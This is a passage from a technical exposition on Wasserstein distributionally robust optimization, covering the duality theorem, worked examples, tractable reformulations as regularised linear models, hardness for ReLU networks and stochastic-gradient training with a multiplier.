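Published proofs of the duality assume different conditions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn cover $p = 1$, convex data spaces and losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions. Gao and Kleywegt allow every finite $p$ and any upper semicontinuous loss, roughly one that takes the higher value wherever it jumps. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, put the same condition on the loss but also allow transport costs that are not a power of a distance.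 Their reference distribution need not come from a dataset. In one application it is Brownian motion, used as a convenient approximation of an insurer's reserves, and the worst case gives an upper bound on the probability of ruin.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) proves duality under the weakest conditions. The loss and the transport cost must be measurable, which excludes only pathological functions. The transport cost from any point to itself must be zero, and the average loss under the reference distribution must not be minus infinity. The proof also requires an interchange condition, under which choosing the best destination for each point and then averaging gives the same value as choosing the best transport plan overall. A finite dataset always satisfies it. The theorem therefore covers deep networks,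 whose loss is neither convex nor concave in the data, although computing the surrogate for each example can still be hard.

The theorem can fail at $\rho = 0$. Take again the loss that is 0 at the origin and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at the origin. When $\rho = 0$ the data cannot move, so the expected loss is 0. But for any $\lambda$, a small enough move raises the loss to 1 with a penalty arbitrarily close to 0, so $\phi_\lambda(0) = 1$ and the right-hand side is 1.

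### One price, $n$ separate problems

The derivation for an empirical distribution again describes the transport plan by one distribution $Q_i$ per example, which gives

$$V(\rho) = \sup_{Q_1, \dots, Q_n} \Big\{ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z)] \; : \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i, Z)] \le \rho \Big\}.$$

Only the shared budget links the examples. To remove the link, choose any $\lambda \ge 0$ and pay the adversary $\lambda$ for each unit of budget that it leaves unspent. For a plan within the budget this payment cannot be negative, so

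$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[\ell(Z)] \;\le\; \lambda \rho + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[\ell(Z) - \lambda\, c(z_i, Z)\big].$$

Each term of the sum on the right now involves a single example. An average never exceeds the largest value, so the adversary can do no better than to send all the weight of $z_i$ to its own best point. That point contributes $\phi_\lambda(z_i)$, and therefore

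$$V(\rho) \le \lambda \rho + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\lambda(z_i) \quad \text{for every } \lambda \ge 0.$$

This half of the theorem, called weak duality, is useful on its own because even a badly chosen $\lambda$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

The bound is exact if the adversary's best destinations $z_i^*$ at multiplier $\lambda$ use exactly the budget, meaning that $c(z_i, z_i^*)$ averages $\rho$. Since $\phi_\lambda(z_i) = \ell(z_i^*) - \lambda\, c(z_i, z_i^*)$, the average loss at these destinations is then the average surrogate plus $\lambda\rho$, which is the upper bound.

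We still have to find such a multiplier $\lambda$. The adversary's total transport cost falls as $\lambda$ rises, but it can jump from above $\rho$ to below it. At the jump, at least one example has two destinations with different transport costs that are equally good after subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost. Dividing weight between the two brings the total to exactly $\rho$. If the total is below $\rho$ even at $\lambda = 0$, then $\lambda = 0$ is the multiplier and increasing $\rho$ gains the adversary nothing. Gao and Kleywegt build their proof on this idea, using almost-best destinations where no best one exists.

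A small example shows the theorem at work. A classifier gets four examples right, and they lie at distances 1, 2, 4 and 8 from its decision boundary. The loss is 1 on or beyond the boundary and 0 before it, and $p = 1$. Taking an example at distance $d$ to the boundary gains 1 and costs $\lambda d$, so its surrogate is $\max(0, 1 - \lambda d)$. For a budget of 0.5, the upper bound is

- 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$, where every surrogate is 0,
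- 0.375 at $\lambda = 0.5$, where only the nearest example has a positive surrogate,
- 0.4375 at $\lambda = 0.25$, where the two nearest do.

The minimum is 0.375, and the adversary can reach it. Moving the nearest example to the boundary uses 0.25 of the budget, since the example has weight 1/4 and travels a distance of 1. The remaining 0.25 is enough to move half of the second example's weight, so the error rate is $0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, moving the second example gives the same value as leaving it in place, so the adversary loses nothing by splitting it.

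### Diminishing returns

$V$ never decreases as the budget grows, because a larger ball contains every distribution in a smaller one. It is also concave, whatever the shape of the loss. To see this, let $Q_0$ be a distribution within budget $\rho_0$ and $Q_1$ one within budget $\rho_1$, and mix them in the proportions $1 - t$ and $t$. Mixing their transport plans in the same proportions gives a plan for the mixture that costs at most $(1-t)\rho_0 + t\rho_1$. The mixture's expected loss is the same weighted average of the two expected losses. Hence

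$$V\big((1-t)\rho_0 + t\rho_1\big) \ge (1-t)V(\rho_0) + tV(\rho_1).$$

With half the budget, for example, the adversary can apply the full-budget plan to half of every example's weight and obtain at least half of the increase in loss. Each additional unit of budget therefore increases the loss by no more than the previous one. Concavity also means that $V$ is either finite at every budget or infinite at every positive budget, as Zhang and colleagues note.

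The worst-case loss is concave in the budget $\rho$ but need not be concave in the radius $\varepsilon$. For example, with squared loss, $p = 2$ and all the data at 0, the worst-case loss is $\rho = \varepsilon^2$, which is linear in the budget but convex in the radius.

The argument fails for $p = \infty$ because mixing two transport plans averages their costs but not their longest moves. In the four-example problem, a $W_\infty$-ball of radius below 1 allows no errors, and the error rate jumps by a quarter at each of the radii 1, 2, 4 and 8. A single multiplier cannot describe these jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat $p = \infty$ separately and obtain a formula without a multiplier. For a dataset, this formula is the adversarial training loss.

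### A proof by tangent lines

Once they have established that $V$ is concave, Zhang and colleagues need only apply the Legendre transform twice. This transform describes a curve by its tangent lines instead of its points. Among all lines of slope $\lambda$ that lie on or above $V$, the lowest is $\lambda\rho + G(\lambda)$, with intercept

$$G(\lambda) = \sup_{\rho \ge 0} \big\{ V(\rho) - \lambda \rho \big\}.$$

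Substituting the definition of $V$ lets the adversary choose both a distribution $Q$ and a budget large enough to reach it. Since the adversary pays for the budget, it takes the smallest one that $Q$ requires, namely $\mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P_n, Q)$. This gives

$$G(\lambda) = \sup_{Q} \big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] - \lambda\, \mathrm{OT}_c(\hat P_n, Q) \big\} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_\lambda(z_i).$$

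The middle expression is the worst case in the fixed-penalty problem with $\gamma = \lambda$. The second equality separates the examples as before.

The second transform recovers the curve from its tangents. At every $\rho > 0$, the height of a concave curve equals the height of the lowest line that lies on or above the whole curve, so

$$V(\rho) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big\{ \lambda \rho + G(\lambda) \big\}.$$

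Only lines with nonnegative slope are needed because $V$ never decreases. The minimising $\lambda$ is the slope of $V$ at $\rho$, or one of its slopes if the curve has a kink there.

This proof needs only convex duality for functions of one real variable, whereas other proofs rely on duality theory for infinite-dimensional problems or on a lengthy construction of near-worst distributions. It also shows that the formula with the averaged surrogate holds for every positive budget if and only if the interchange condition holds for every positive multiplier.

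### What an extra unit of budget costs

As the slope of $V$, the multiplier measures how much worst-case loss a small extra unit of budget adds. Consider the squared loss $\ell(z) = z^2$ on the real line with squared distance as the cost, and let $s$ be the root-mean-square of the data. For $\lambda > 1$, the best destination for example $z_i$ is $\lambda z_i/(\lambda - 1)$, and its surrogate is $\lambda z_i^2/(\lambda - 1)$. Minimising over $\lambda$ gives

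$$\lambda = 1 + \frac{s}{\varepsilon}, \qquad V(\varepsilon^2) = (s + \varepsilon)^2.$$

With $s = 1$ and a radius of 0.1, the budget is 0.01, the multiplier is 11 and the worst-case loss is 1.21. If the budget rises by 0.001, the estimated increase in the worst-case loss is $11 \times 0.001 = 0.011$. The actual increase is 0.0108, slightly less because the worst-case loss is concave in the budget.

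A tangent to a concave curve never lies below it, so solving the problem at one budget $\rho$ gives an upper bound at every other budget $\rho'$:

$$V(\rho') \le V(\rho) + \lambda(\rho' - \rho).$$

In the example, doubling the radius to 0.2 raises the budget to 0.04. The tangent gives an upper bound of 1.54, and the exact value is 1.44. The bound becomes looser as $\rho'$ moves away from the budget at which we found $\lambda$.

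The multiplier is in units of loss per unit of transport cost, so like a radius it has no meaning until we know the cost. It is also a price per unit of budget, not per unit of radius. The corresponding rate for the radius is

$$\frac{dV}{d\varepsilon} = p\,\varepsilon^{p-1} \lambda,$$

which is 2.2 in the example. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, study decisions based on noisy observations and introduce a related measure, the "price of ambiguity", for the cost of increasing ambiguity.

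### Where radius and multiplier fail to match

In the squared-loss example with $s > 0$, each radius has its own multiplier. When $s = 1$, radii of 0.1, 1 and 10 correspond to multipliers of 11, 2 and 1.1, so a fixed-penalty problem with $\gamma = 11$ has an achieved radius of 0.1. In general, the achieved radius is $s/(\gamma - 1)$, so the same penalty gives a radius of 0.3 for data three times as spread out. Converting between penalty and radius requires the data and, in a learning problem, the model, which is still changing during training.

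For some losses no conversion exists. Take $p = 1$ and $\ell(z) = |z|$ on the real line. Moving a point by one unit raises its loss by at most 1, and moving it away from zero achieves this increase at any distance. The surrogate is therefore

$$\phi_\lambda(z_i) = \begin{cases} |z_i| & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1, \\ \infty & \text{if } \lambda < 1, \end{cases}$$

and the minimum in the duality formula is always at $\lambda = 1$:

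$$V(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |z_i| + \varepsilon.$$

The graph is a straight line with slope 1, so all radii share one multiplier. In the fixed-penalty problem, a penalty of 0.99 gives an infinite value because each unit of movement adds 1 to the loss but only 0.99 to the penalty. A penalty of 1.01 leaves the data where they are, so the result is the ordinary average loss with no robustness. At exactly 1, the adversary does equally well by staying put or moving outwards by any amount, so every radius is consistent with the penalty.

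Gao and Kleywegt give a condition under which this happens. The multiplier can't be lower than the growth rate of the loss (the limit of its increase per unit of transport cost at remote points), since any lower value makes the surrogate infinite. If moving an example never increases the loss by more than the growth rate times the transport cost, the multiplier equals the growth rate at every radius. Otherwise, it is above the growth rate for small enough radii.

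A common learning problem that meets this condition is training a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ and logistic loss, when features are unbounded, labels are fixed, and distance is Euclidean with $p = 1$. The loss never rises faster than $\lVert w \rVert$ per unit of distance, and it approaches that rate far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The multiplier is therefore $\lVert w \rVert$ at every radius, and it changes during training as $w$ changes.

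Conversely, one radius has many multipliers where $V$ has a kink. In the four-example problem, the adversary takes the nearest examples first, and the slope of $V$ drops each time the adversary finishes with one.

| Budget $\rho$ | Worst-case error rate | Multiplier $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.25 | Rises from 0 to 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | Any value from 0.5 to 1 |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
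| 0.75 | 0.5 | Any value from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Between 0.75 and 1.75 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | 0.75 | Any value from 0.125 to 0.25 |
| Between 1.75 and 3.75 | Rises from 0.75 to 1 | 0.125 |
| 3.75 | 1 | Any value from 0 to 0.125 |
| Above 3.75 | 1 | 0 |

At a budget of 0.25, the slope of the error rate drops from 1 to 0.5. Removing a little budget therefore lowers the error rate twice as fast as adding a little raises it. Penalties of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 all produce the same worst-case distribution, with an achieved budget of 0.25.

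The table also contains straight segments, which cause the same problem as the loss $|z|$, but over a limited range. To reach a budget of 0.5, the penalty has to be exactly 0.5, and even then every budget from 0.25 to 0.75 is equally good for the adversary. The worst-case value is easier to recover than the worst-case distribution. At a penalty of 0.5, the average surrogate is 0.125, and adding $0.5\rho$ gives the correct error rate for every budget $\rho$ in that range.

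### The worst-case distribution

When a worst-case distribution exists, it moves weight from each example only to points that maximise the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. If $\lambda$ is positive, it also uses the whole budget. In the squared-loss example with $s > 0$, every data point $z_i$ moves away from zero by the same proportion, to $(1 + \varepsilon/s)\,z_i$. Large values move farthest because the squared loss is steepest there.

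Gao and Kleywegt prove that the adversary never needs more than $n + 1$ points. Whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one of the form

$$Q^* = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \ne j} \delta_{z_i^*} + \frac{q}{n}\, \delta_{z_j'} + \frac{1 - q}{n}\, \delta_{z_j''},$$

which moves all examples but one as a whole and splits the weight of example $j$ between two destinations. The reason is that once the possible destinations are known, dividing the weight among them is a linear program. Because a single budget constraint links the examples, at most one of them needs splitting. In the four-example problem with a budget of 0.5, the split example is the second.

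If the loss is concave in the data, the data space is convex and the cost is convex in the destination, the adversary doesn't need to split any example. Moving both halves of a split example to their average position doesn't raise the transport cost or lower the loss.

Splitting usually matters little in a large dataset. Gao and Kleywegt consider an adversary that has to divide each example into $K$ equal pieces and move every piece as a whole. If the loss satisfies their extended Lipschitz bound and the multiplier exceeds the growth rate, the worst-case loss under this restriction is lower than the unrestricted one by at most a constant divided by $nK$. In the four-example problem, an adversary with a budget of 0.5 reaches an error rate of 0.25 if it can't split examples and 0.375 if it can.

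The transport plan also links each original example to the point it is moved to. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, consider this an advantage because a modeller can see how each example would have to change to produce the worst case.

Sometimes no worst-case distribution exists. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single data point at 0, the loss $\max(0, z - 1)$ and $p = 1$. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move probability $0.1/M$ from 0 to any point $M > 1$, which gives an expected loss of $0.1 - 0.1/M$. This approaches 0.1 as $M$ grows, but no distribution within the radius reaches 0.1.

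| Share of the weight moved | Distance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.099 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.0999 |

The expected loss can approach 0.1 but never reaches it. The loss at every point other than 0 is strictly smaller than that point's distance from 0, so any distribution whose average distance from 0 is at most 0.1 has an expected loss below 0.1. Duality still gives the correct supremum, 0.1, with $\lambda = 1$.

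For data in Euclidean space, Gao and Kleywegt trace the problem to the loss's growth rate. If the multiplier exceeds the growth rate, the penalty for moving to a remote point outweighs the increase in loss, so the adversary's best destinations lie at finite distances and a worst-case distribution exists. If the two are equal, as they are here, existence depends on whether moves to the best destinations can use up the budget. For the loss $|z|$ they can, because every outward move is equally good. For $\max(0, z - 1)$ they cannot, because the only best destination when the multiplier is 1 is 0, which uses none of the budget.

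Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, for the losses they cover, a worst-case distribution always exists if the data space is closed and bounded. This helps with stress tests, which need an actual distribution as well as a worst-case value. But the result then also depends on the bounds, as it did for the squared loss with $p = 1$.

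## When the fixed-radius problem can be solved

To solve the dual problem, the trainer must maximise over data points to evaluate each robust surrogate loss, and minimise over the multiplier and the model parameters together. The maximisation is easy if the loss is concave in the data, and the minimisation is easy if the loss is convex in the parameters. Few losses in machine learning have both properties, so most tractability results rely on additional structure.

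### Losses built from concave pieces

The losses for which Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn prove duality, with $p = 1$ and a norm as the distance, are maxima of $K$ concave functions $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ of the data. Affine functions are concave, and a maximum of affine functions is convex, so this class includes some convex losses too. The hinge loss of a support vector machine, for instance, has two affine pieces. The surrogate then splits into one problem per piece:

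$$\phi_\lambda(z_i) = \max_{k \le K} \; \sup_{z} \big\{ \ell_k(z) - \lambda \lVert z - z_i \rVert \big\}.$$

Each problem maximises a concave function over the data space, which must be closed and convex, so every local maximum is a global one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn replace each maximisation with its dual minimisation and combine these with the minimisation over $\lambda$. The result is one finite convex program whose optimal value is the exact worst-case expected loss. Its size grows with $nK$ and does not depend on the radius. If the pieces aren't concave, the program still gives an upper bound.

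For several losses, the program is linear if linear inequalities define the data space and the distance is the 1-norm or the maximum norm. But training may still be hard even when the worst-case loss of a fixed model is easy to compute.

| Loss as a function of the data | Worst case for a fixed model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum of affine functions | Linear program | Convex if slopes and intercepts are linear in $\theta$ |
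| Minimum of affine functions | Linear program | Non-convex in general |
| 1 outside a polytope, 0 inside | Linear program | Non-convex in general if the polytope depends on $\theta$ |

The last row shows why testing a linear classifier is easier than training one. A given classifier's error on an example jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary, so its worst-case error rate is easy to compute, as in the four-example problem. But finding the classifier with the lowest worst-case error rate is a non-convex problem.

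The number of pieces can also be an obstacle. Suppose a loss sums costs over 20 periods, and each period's cost is the maximum of two functions. The loss has $2^{20}$ pieces, more than a million, when written as a single maximum. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid this by using a transport cost that is also a sum over periods. The surrogate then separates by period, and each example needs only 40 pieces.

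### Average loss plus a norm

If the data can take any value in Euclidean space, we can solve the piecewise-affine case by hand. Let

$$\ell(z) = \max_{k \le K} \big\{ \langle a_k, z \rangle + b_k \big\}$$

and write the destination of example $z_i$ as $z_i + u$. Piece $k$ contributes

$$\langle a_k, z_i \rangle + b_k + \sup_u \big\{ \langle a_k, u \rangle - \lambda \lVert u \rVert \big\}.$$

The supremum depends on the dual norm $\lVert a \rVert_* = \max_{\lVert u \rVert \le 1} \langle a, u \rangle$, the fastest rate at which an affine function with slope $a$ can rise per unit of distance. If $\lVert a_k \rVert_* \le \lambda$, no move pays for itself and the supremum is 0. If $\lVert a_k \rVert_* > \lambda$, a move in the steepest direction is profitable and a move twice as long is twice as profitable, so the supremum is infinite. The surrogate therefore equals $\ell(z_i)$ if $\lambda$ is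 at least the largest dual norm, and is infinite otherwise. Minimising $\lambda\varepsilon$ plus the average surrogate selects the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps it finite:

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_1(Q, \hat P_n) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(Z)] = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i) + \varepsilon \max_{k \le K} \lVert a_k \rVert_*.$$

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the 1-norm and the maximum norm are dual to each other.

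Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn apply their program to an investor who puts a share $x_j$ of the capital into asset $j$. The investor minimises the average loss plus $r$ times the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of losses. With an auxiliary threshold added as a variable, this objective is a maximum of two affine functions of the returns, with slopes $-x$ and $-(1 + r/\alpha)x$. If returns are unbounded, robustness adds $\varepsilon(1 + r/\alpha)\lVert x \rVert_*$ to the objective, which is $6\varepsilon \lVert x \rVert_*$ for $r = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. Under the Euclidean distance, holding one of ten assets adds $6\varepsilon$ and holding all ten equally adds $1.9\varepsilon$, so a large radius favours equal shares. Under the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the shares, which is 1 for every portfolio without short-selling, so the radius does not affect the choice.

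The formula extends to every convex loss with a finite Lipschitz constant, which replaces the largest dual norm. If the data space is bounded, the formula is only an upper bound because the adversary may not be able to move mass far enough. For the earlier loss $\max(0, z - 1)$, with all the data at 0 and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives 0.1. If no data point can exceed 2, the adversary does best by moving 5% of the mass to 2, which gives an expected loss of 0.05. The convex program accounts for limits on the data space and returns the exact value.

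### Which distance gives which penalty

For linear models, the formula turns robust training into familiar forms of regularisation. Let $m_i = y_i \langle w, x_i \rangle$ be the margin of an example with label $y_i = \pm 1$. The support vector machine has loss $L(m) = \max(0, 1 - m)$, and logistic regression has $L(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. Both are convex in the features with Lipschitz constant $\lVert w \rVert_*$. With $p = 1$, unbounded features and fixed labels, the fixed-radius problem is therefore

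$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(m_i) + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*.$$

The radius is the regularisation coefficient, and the distance determines which norm of the weights is penalised. The Euclidean distance gives the penalty $\lVert w \rVert_2$. The maximum norm, under which all features can shift at once, gives the penalty $\lVert w \rVert_1$, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

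Standard support vector machines use the squared-norm penalty $b\lVert w \rVert_2^2$. A nonzero solution $w$ also solves the robust problem with radius $2b\lVert w \rVert_2$, rather than $b$, because the two penalties have the same gradient at $w$. For $b = 0.01$ and $\lVert w \rVert_2 = 5$, the radius is 0.1.

If labels can change at a price $\kappa$, the penalty is no longer just a norm. The duality formula gives

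$$\min_{w,\; \lambda \ge \lVert w \rVert_*} \; \lambda\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big\{ L(m_i),\; L(-m_i) - \lambda\kappa \big\},$$

where the second term in the maximum is the loss after a label flip, less the cost of the flip. The problem is still convex in $w$ and $\lambda$ together.

In linear regression with the absolute loss $|y - \langle w, x \rangle|$ and $p = 1$, the penalty is again $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_*$ when responses are fixed. If responses can also move, and each unit of movement adds $\kappa$ to the transport distance, the penalty becomes $\varepsilon \max\{\lVert w \rVert_*, 1/\kappa\}$. This penalty does not depend on the weights until $\lVert w \rVert_*$ exceeds $1/\kappa$, because below that threshold the adversary can raise the loss more by shifting the responses than by shifting the inputs.

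For the squared loss, which needs $p = 2$, let $s$ be the root-mean-square residual. Moving the features of an example by a distance $d_i$ changes its residual by at most $\lVert w \rVert_* d_i$. The root-mean-square of the $d_i$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the new root-mean-square residual is at most $s + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$. The adversary reaches this limit by enlarging all residuals in the same proportion, and the worst-case loss is

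$$\big(s + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*\big)^2.$$

Minimising this expression is the same as minimising $s + \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_*$. With the maximum norm on the features, this is the square-root lasso, which agrees with the result in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference*.

| Model | Exponent | Distance between features | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine or logistic regression, labels fixed | $p = 1$ | Euclidean | Average loss $+\; \varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_2$ |
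| The same | $p = 1$ | Maximum norm | Average loss $+\; \varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$ |
| Regression with absolute loss, responses fixed | $p = 1$ | Any norm | Average loss $+\; \varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_*$ |
| Square-root lasso, responses fixed | $p = 2$ | Maximum norm | $s + \varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$ |

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022) review earlier work and point out that the exact results for $p = 1$ assume convex losses and unbounded data. For bounded data, such as pixel intensities and percentages, the norm penalty can overstate the worst case, which makes training more cautious than the chosen radius requires.

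### Small radii and the gradient norm

For $p > 1$ and a small radius, the worst case depends mainly on how steep the loss is at the training examples. Moving $z_i$ a short distance $d_i$ raises its loss by about $\lVert \nabla_z \ell(\theta; z_i) \rVert_* d_i$, where the gradient is with respect to the data and not the parameters. Hölder's inequality gives the best division of the budget among the examples, and the result is

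$$\sup_{Q:\, W_p(Q, \hat P_n) \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i) + \varepsilon \Big( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \nabla_z \ell(\theta; z_i) \rVert_*^q \Big)^{1/q},$$

with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For $p = 2$ the penalty is the root-mean-square gradient norm, and each example moves in proportion to its own gradient norm. For $p = \infty$ the penalty is the average gradient norm.

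In the earlier squared-loss example, where $s$ is the root-mean-square of the data, the approximation gives $s^2 + 2s\varepsilon$ and the exact value is $(s + \varepsilon)^2$. For $s = 1$, these are 1.20 and 1.21 at a radius of 0.1, and 3 and 4 at a radius of 1. The approximation is too low in both cases, so it is not a certificate.

Gao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of losses that need not be convex or smooth, the error is of order $\varepsilon^{\min(2, p)}$ with high probability. The exponent 2 comes from the curvature of the loss. The exponent $p$ arises because the adversary can move a share $(\varepsilon/D)^p$ of the mass a fixed distance $D$, which raises the expected loss by an amount of order $\varepsilon^p$ that the local gradients do not capture.

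Under the approximation, the amount of regularisation at a given radius also depends on the exponent $p$. Suppose a quarter of the examples for a support vector machine have margins below 1. Only those examples have a nonzero gradient, and its norm is $\lVert w \rVert_*$. For small radii, the penalty with $p = 2$ is about $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_* \sqrt{0.25}$, half the penalty with $p = 1$.

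For $p = 1$, long and short moves both give gains of order $\varepsilon$, so local gradients are not enough. Gao and colleagues instead use a global slope, the largest rise in loss per unit distance from a training example to any other point. The average loss plus $\varepsilon$ times the largest global slope is an upper bound on the worst case. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with $\varepsilon$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1.

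The two bounds can differ. In the four-example problem, the nearest example is at distance 1 from the boundary, so the largest global slope is 1 and the upper bound on the error rate is $\varepsilon$. The upper bound is exact up to a radius of 0.25, where the adversary has used all the weight of the nearest example. At a radius of 0.5, the bound is 0.5 but the true worst case is 0.375. With $n$ examples, the steepest one has only $1/n$ of the weight, so the bound can stop being exact at a very small radius.

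### Why neural networks are harder

A ReLU network is built from units that output $\max(0, t)$. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation of an input within a box is NP-hard for such networks, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP. One hidden layer is enough for this. Take any graph, give the network one input per vertex, and let the loss be the network output

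$$f(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } (i, j)} |x_i - x_j|, \qquad |t| = \max(0, t) + \max(0, -t),$$

which needs two ReLU units per edge. Put a single training example at the origin and let the adversary move every coordinate by at most 1, as in the case $p = \infty$ with the maximum norm. Because $f$ is convex, its maximum lies at a corner of the cube, where every coordinate is $1$ or $-1$. A corner splits the vertices into two groups, and $f$ is twice the number of edges between them. Finding the worst case therefore means finding the largest cut of the graph, a classic NP-hard problem.

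Choosing $p = 1$ does not help. Since $f$ is convex and piecewise affine, the exact formula applies, and the worst case is $\varepsilon$ times the largest dual norm among the slopes of $f$. But $f$ can have as many as $2^E$ slopes for $E$ edges, and the largest dual norm is again twice the largest cut.

These results concern the hardest networks, so a particular trained network may be easier. Practitioners often search for bad perturbations by gradient ascent. Each perturbation they find gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a failed search does not prove that the model is robust. A Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound, which may be far too high. Sinha and colleagues instead fix a penalty large enough to make the inner maximisation concave, and give up control of the radius.

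### Optimising the multiplier with the model

For linear models, the trainer can keep the radius and still use stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using one random example at a time. Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018), in *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this by treating the multiplier as one more parameter. Their $\delta$ bounds a quadratic transport cost, so it is the budget $\rho$. The transport cost may weight directions differently at different data points. In one of their applications, it is lower for stock returns that the market expects to be volatile.

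The method requires a loss $\ell(\langle \theta, x \rangle)$ that depends on the data only through a linear score. With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the cheapest way to change the score by $t$ is to move $x$ a distance $|t| / \lVert \theta \rVert$ along $\theta$. The surrogate is then a search over one number, whatever the number of features:

$$\phi_\lambda(x) = \sup_{t} \Big\{ \ell\big(\langle \theta, x \rangle + t\big) - \lambda \frac{t^2}{\lVert \theta \rVert^2} \Big\}.$$

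If $\ell$ is convex in $\theta$, the dual objective $\lambda\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \phi_\lambda(x_i)$ is jointly convex in $\theta$ and $\lambda$. For each fixed destination, the loss is convex in $\theta$ and the transport penalty is linear in $\lambda$, and taking the supremum over destinations preserves convexity.

In its simplest form, each step of the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw an example $x$ at random and find its worst destination $\tilde x$ at the current $\theta$ and $\lambda$.
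2. Move $\theta$ against the gradient of the loss at $\tilde x$.
3. Change $\lambda$ by a small multiple of $\lVert \tilde x - x \rVert^2 - \rho$.

The last step enforces the radius $\rho$ by raising the multiplier when the adversary's average transport cost exceeds $\rho$ and lowering it when the cost is below $\rho$, until the two are equal.

The multiplier $\lambda$ grows without limit as the radius shrinks, so small radii need an adjustment. In the squared-loss example with $s = 1$, radii of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 have multipliers of 11, 101 and 1001, but the product $\lambda\varepsilon$ stays close to 1, at 1.1, 1.01 and 1.001. Blanchet and colleagues therefore optimise $\lambda\sqrt{\rho}$ instead of $\lambda$, which keeps the problem well scaled. They suggest that the same rescaling may help in the deep-learning setting of Sinha and colleagues.

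The speed of convergence depends on the budget. All the results assume that the loss is convex and grows at most quadratically, and that the data have finite fourth moments.

| Budget | Steps to reach an error of $a$ | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Below a threshold $\delta_1$ | Order $1/a$ | Loss twice differentiable with bounded second derivative and locally strongly convex; bounded parameter set; data not degenerate |
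| Between $\delta_1$ and a larger threshold $\delta_0$ | Order $1/a^2$ | As above, without local strong convexity |
| Larger budgets | Order $1/a^2$ | Loss a maximum of finitely many smooth functions |

In the first row, "not degenerate" means that the score and the slope of the loss are both away from zero with positive probability. Each step also includes the one-dimensional search, whose computation grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy. The number of steps does not depend on the number of training examples.

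Ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a convex loss needs on the order of $1/a^2$ steps, so robustness does not worsen the rate and sometimes improves it. In least-squares regression with fewer examples than features, many parameter vectors fit the data equally well, so the ordinary objective is flat in some directions. The robust objective curves in every direction near its minimum, which speeds up convergence.

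Blanchet and colleagues argue that budgets usually fall below $\delta_1$ in practice, because they shrink as the sample grows while $\delta_1$ does not. That holds for a radius that covers sampling error, but one that covers a shift in the data source may stay in the slower range. Logistic regression can satisfy the conditions for the fast rate, but only the slower rate applies to the hinge loss because it has a kink. Neural networks fall outside the assumptions because their loss is not a function of one linear score.

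### Entropic smoothing

Another approach changes the ambiguity set so that an average replaces the maximum over data points. It adds a charge for transport plans that concentrate mass on a few points. Let $\nu$ be a reference distribution on the data space, for instance the uniform one, and let $\tau > 0$ set the amount of smoothing. If $Q_i$ again describes where the mass of example $z_i$ goes, the constraint is

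$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[c(z_i, Z)] + \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(Q_i, \nu) \Big\} \le \rho.$$

The distributions that satisfy it form a Sinkhorn ambiguity set. Repeating the duality argument with the extra term gives the surrogate

$$\phi_\lambda^\tau(z_i) = \lambda\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[ \exp\Big( \frac{\ell(Z) - \lambda\, c(z_i, Z)}{\lambda\tau} \Big) \Big],$$

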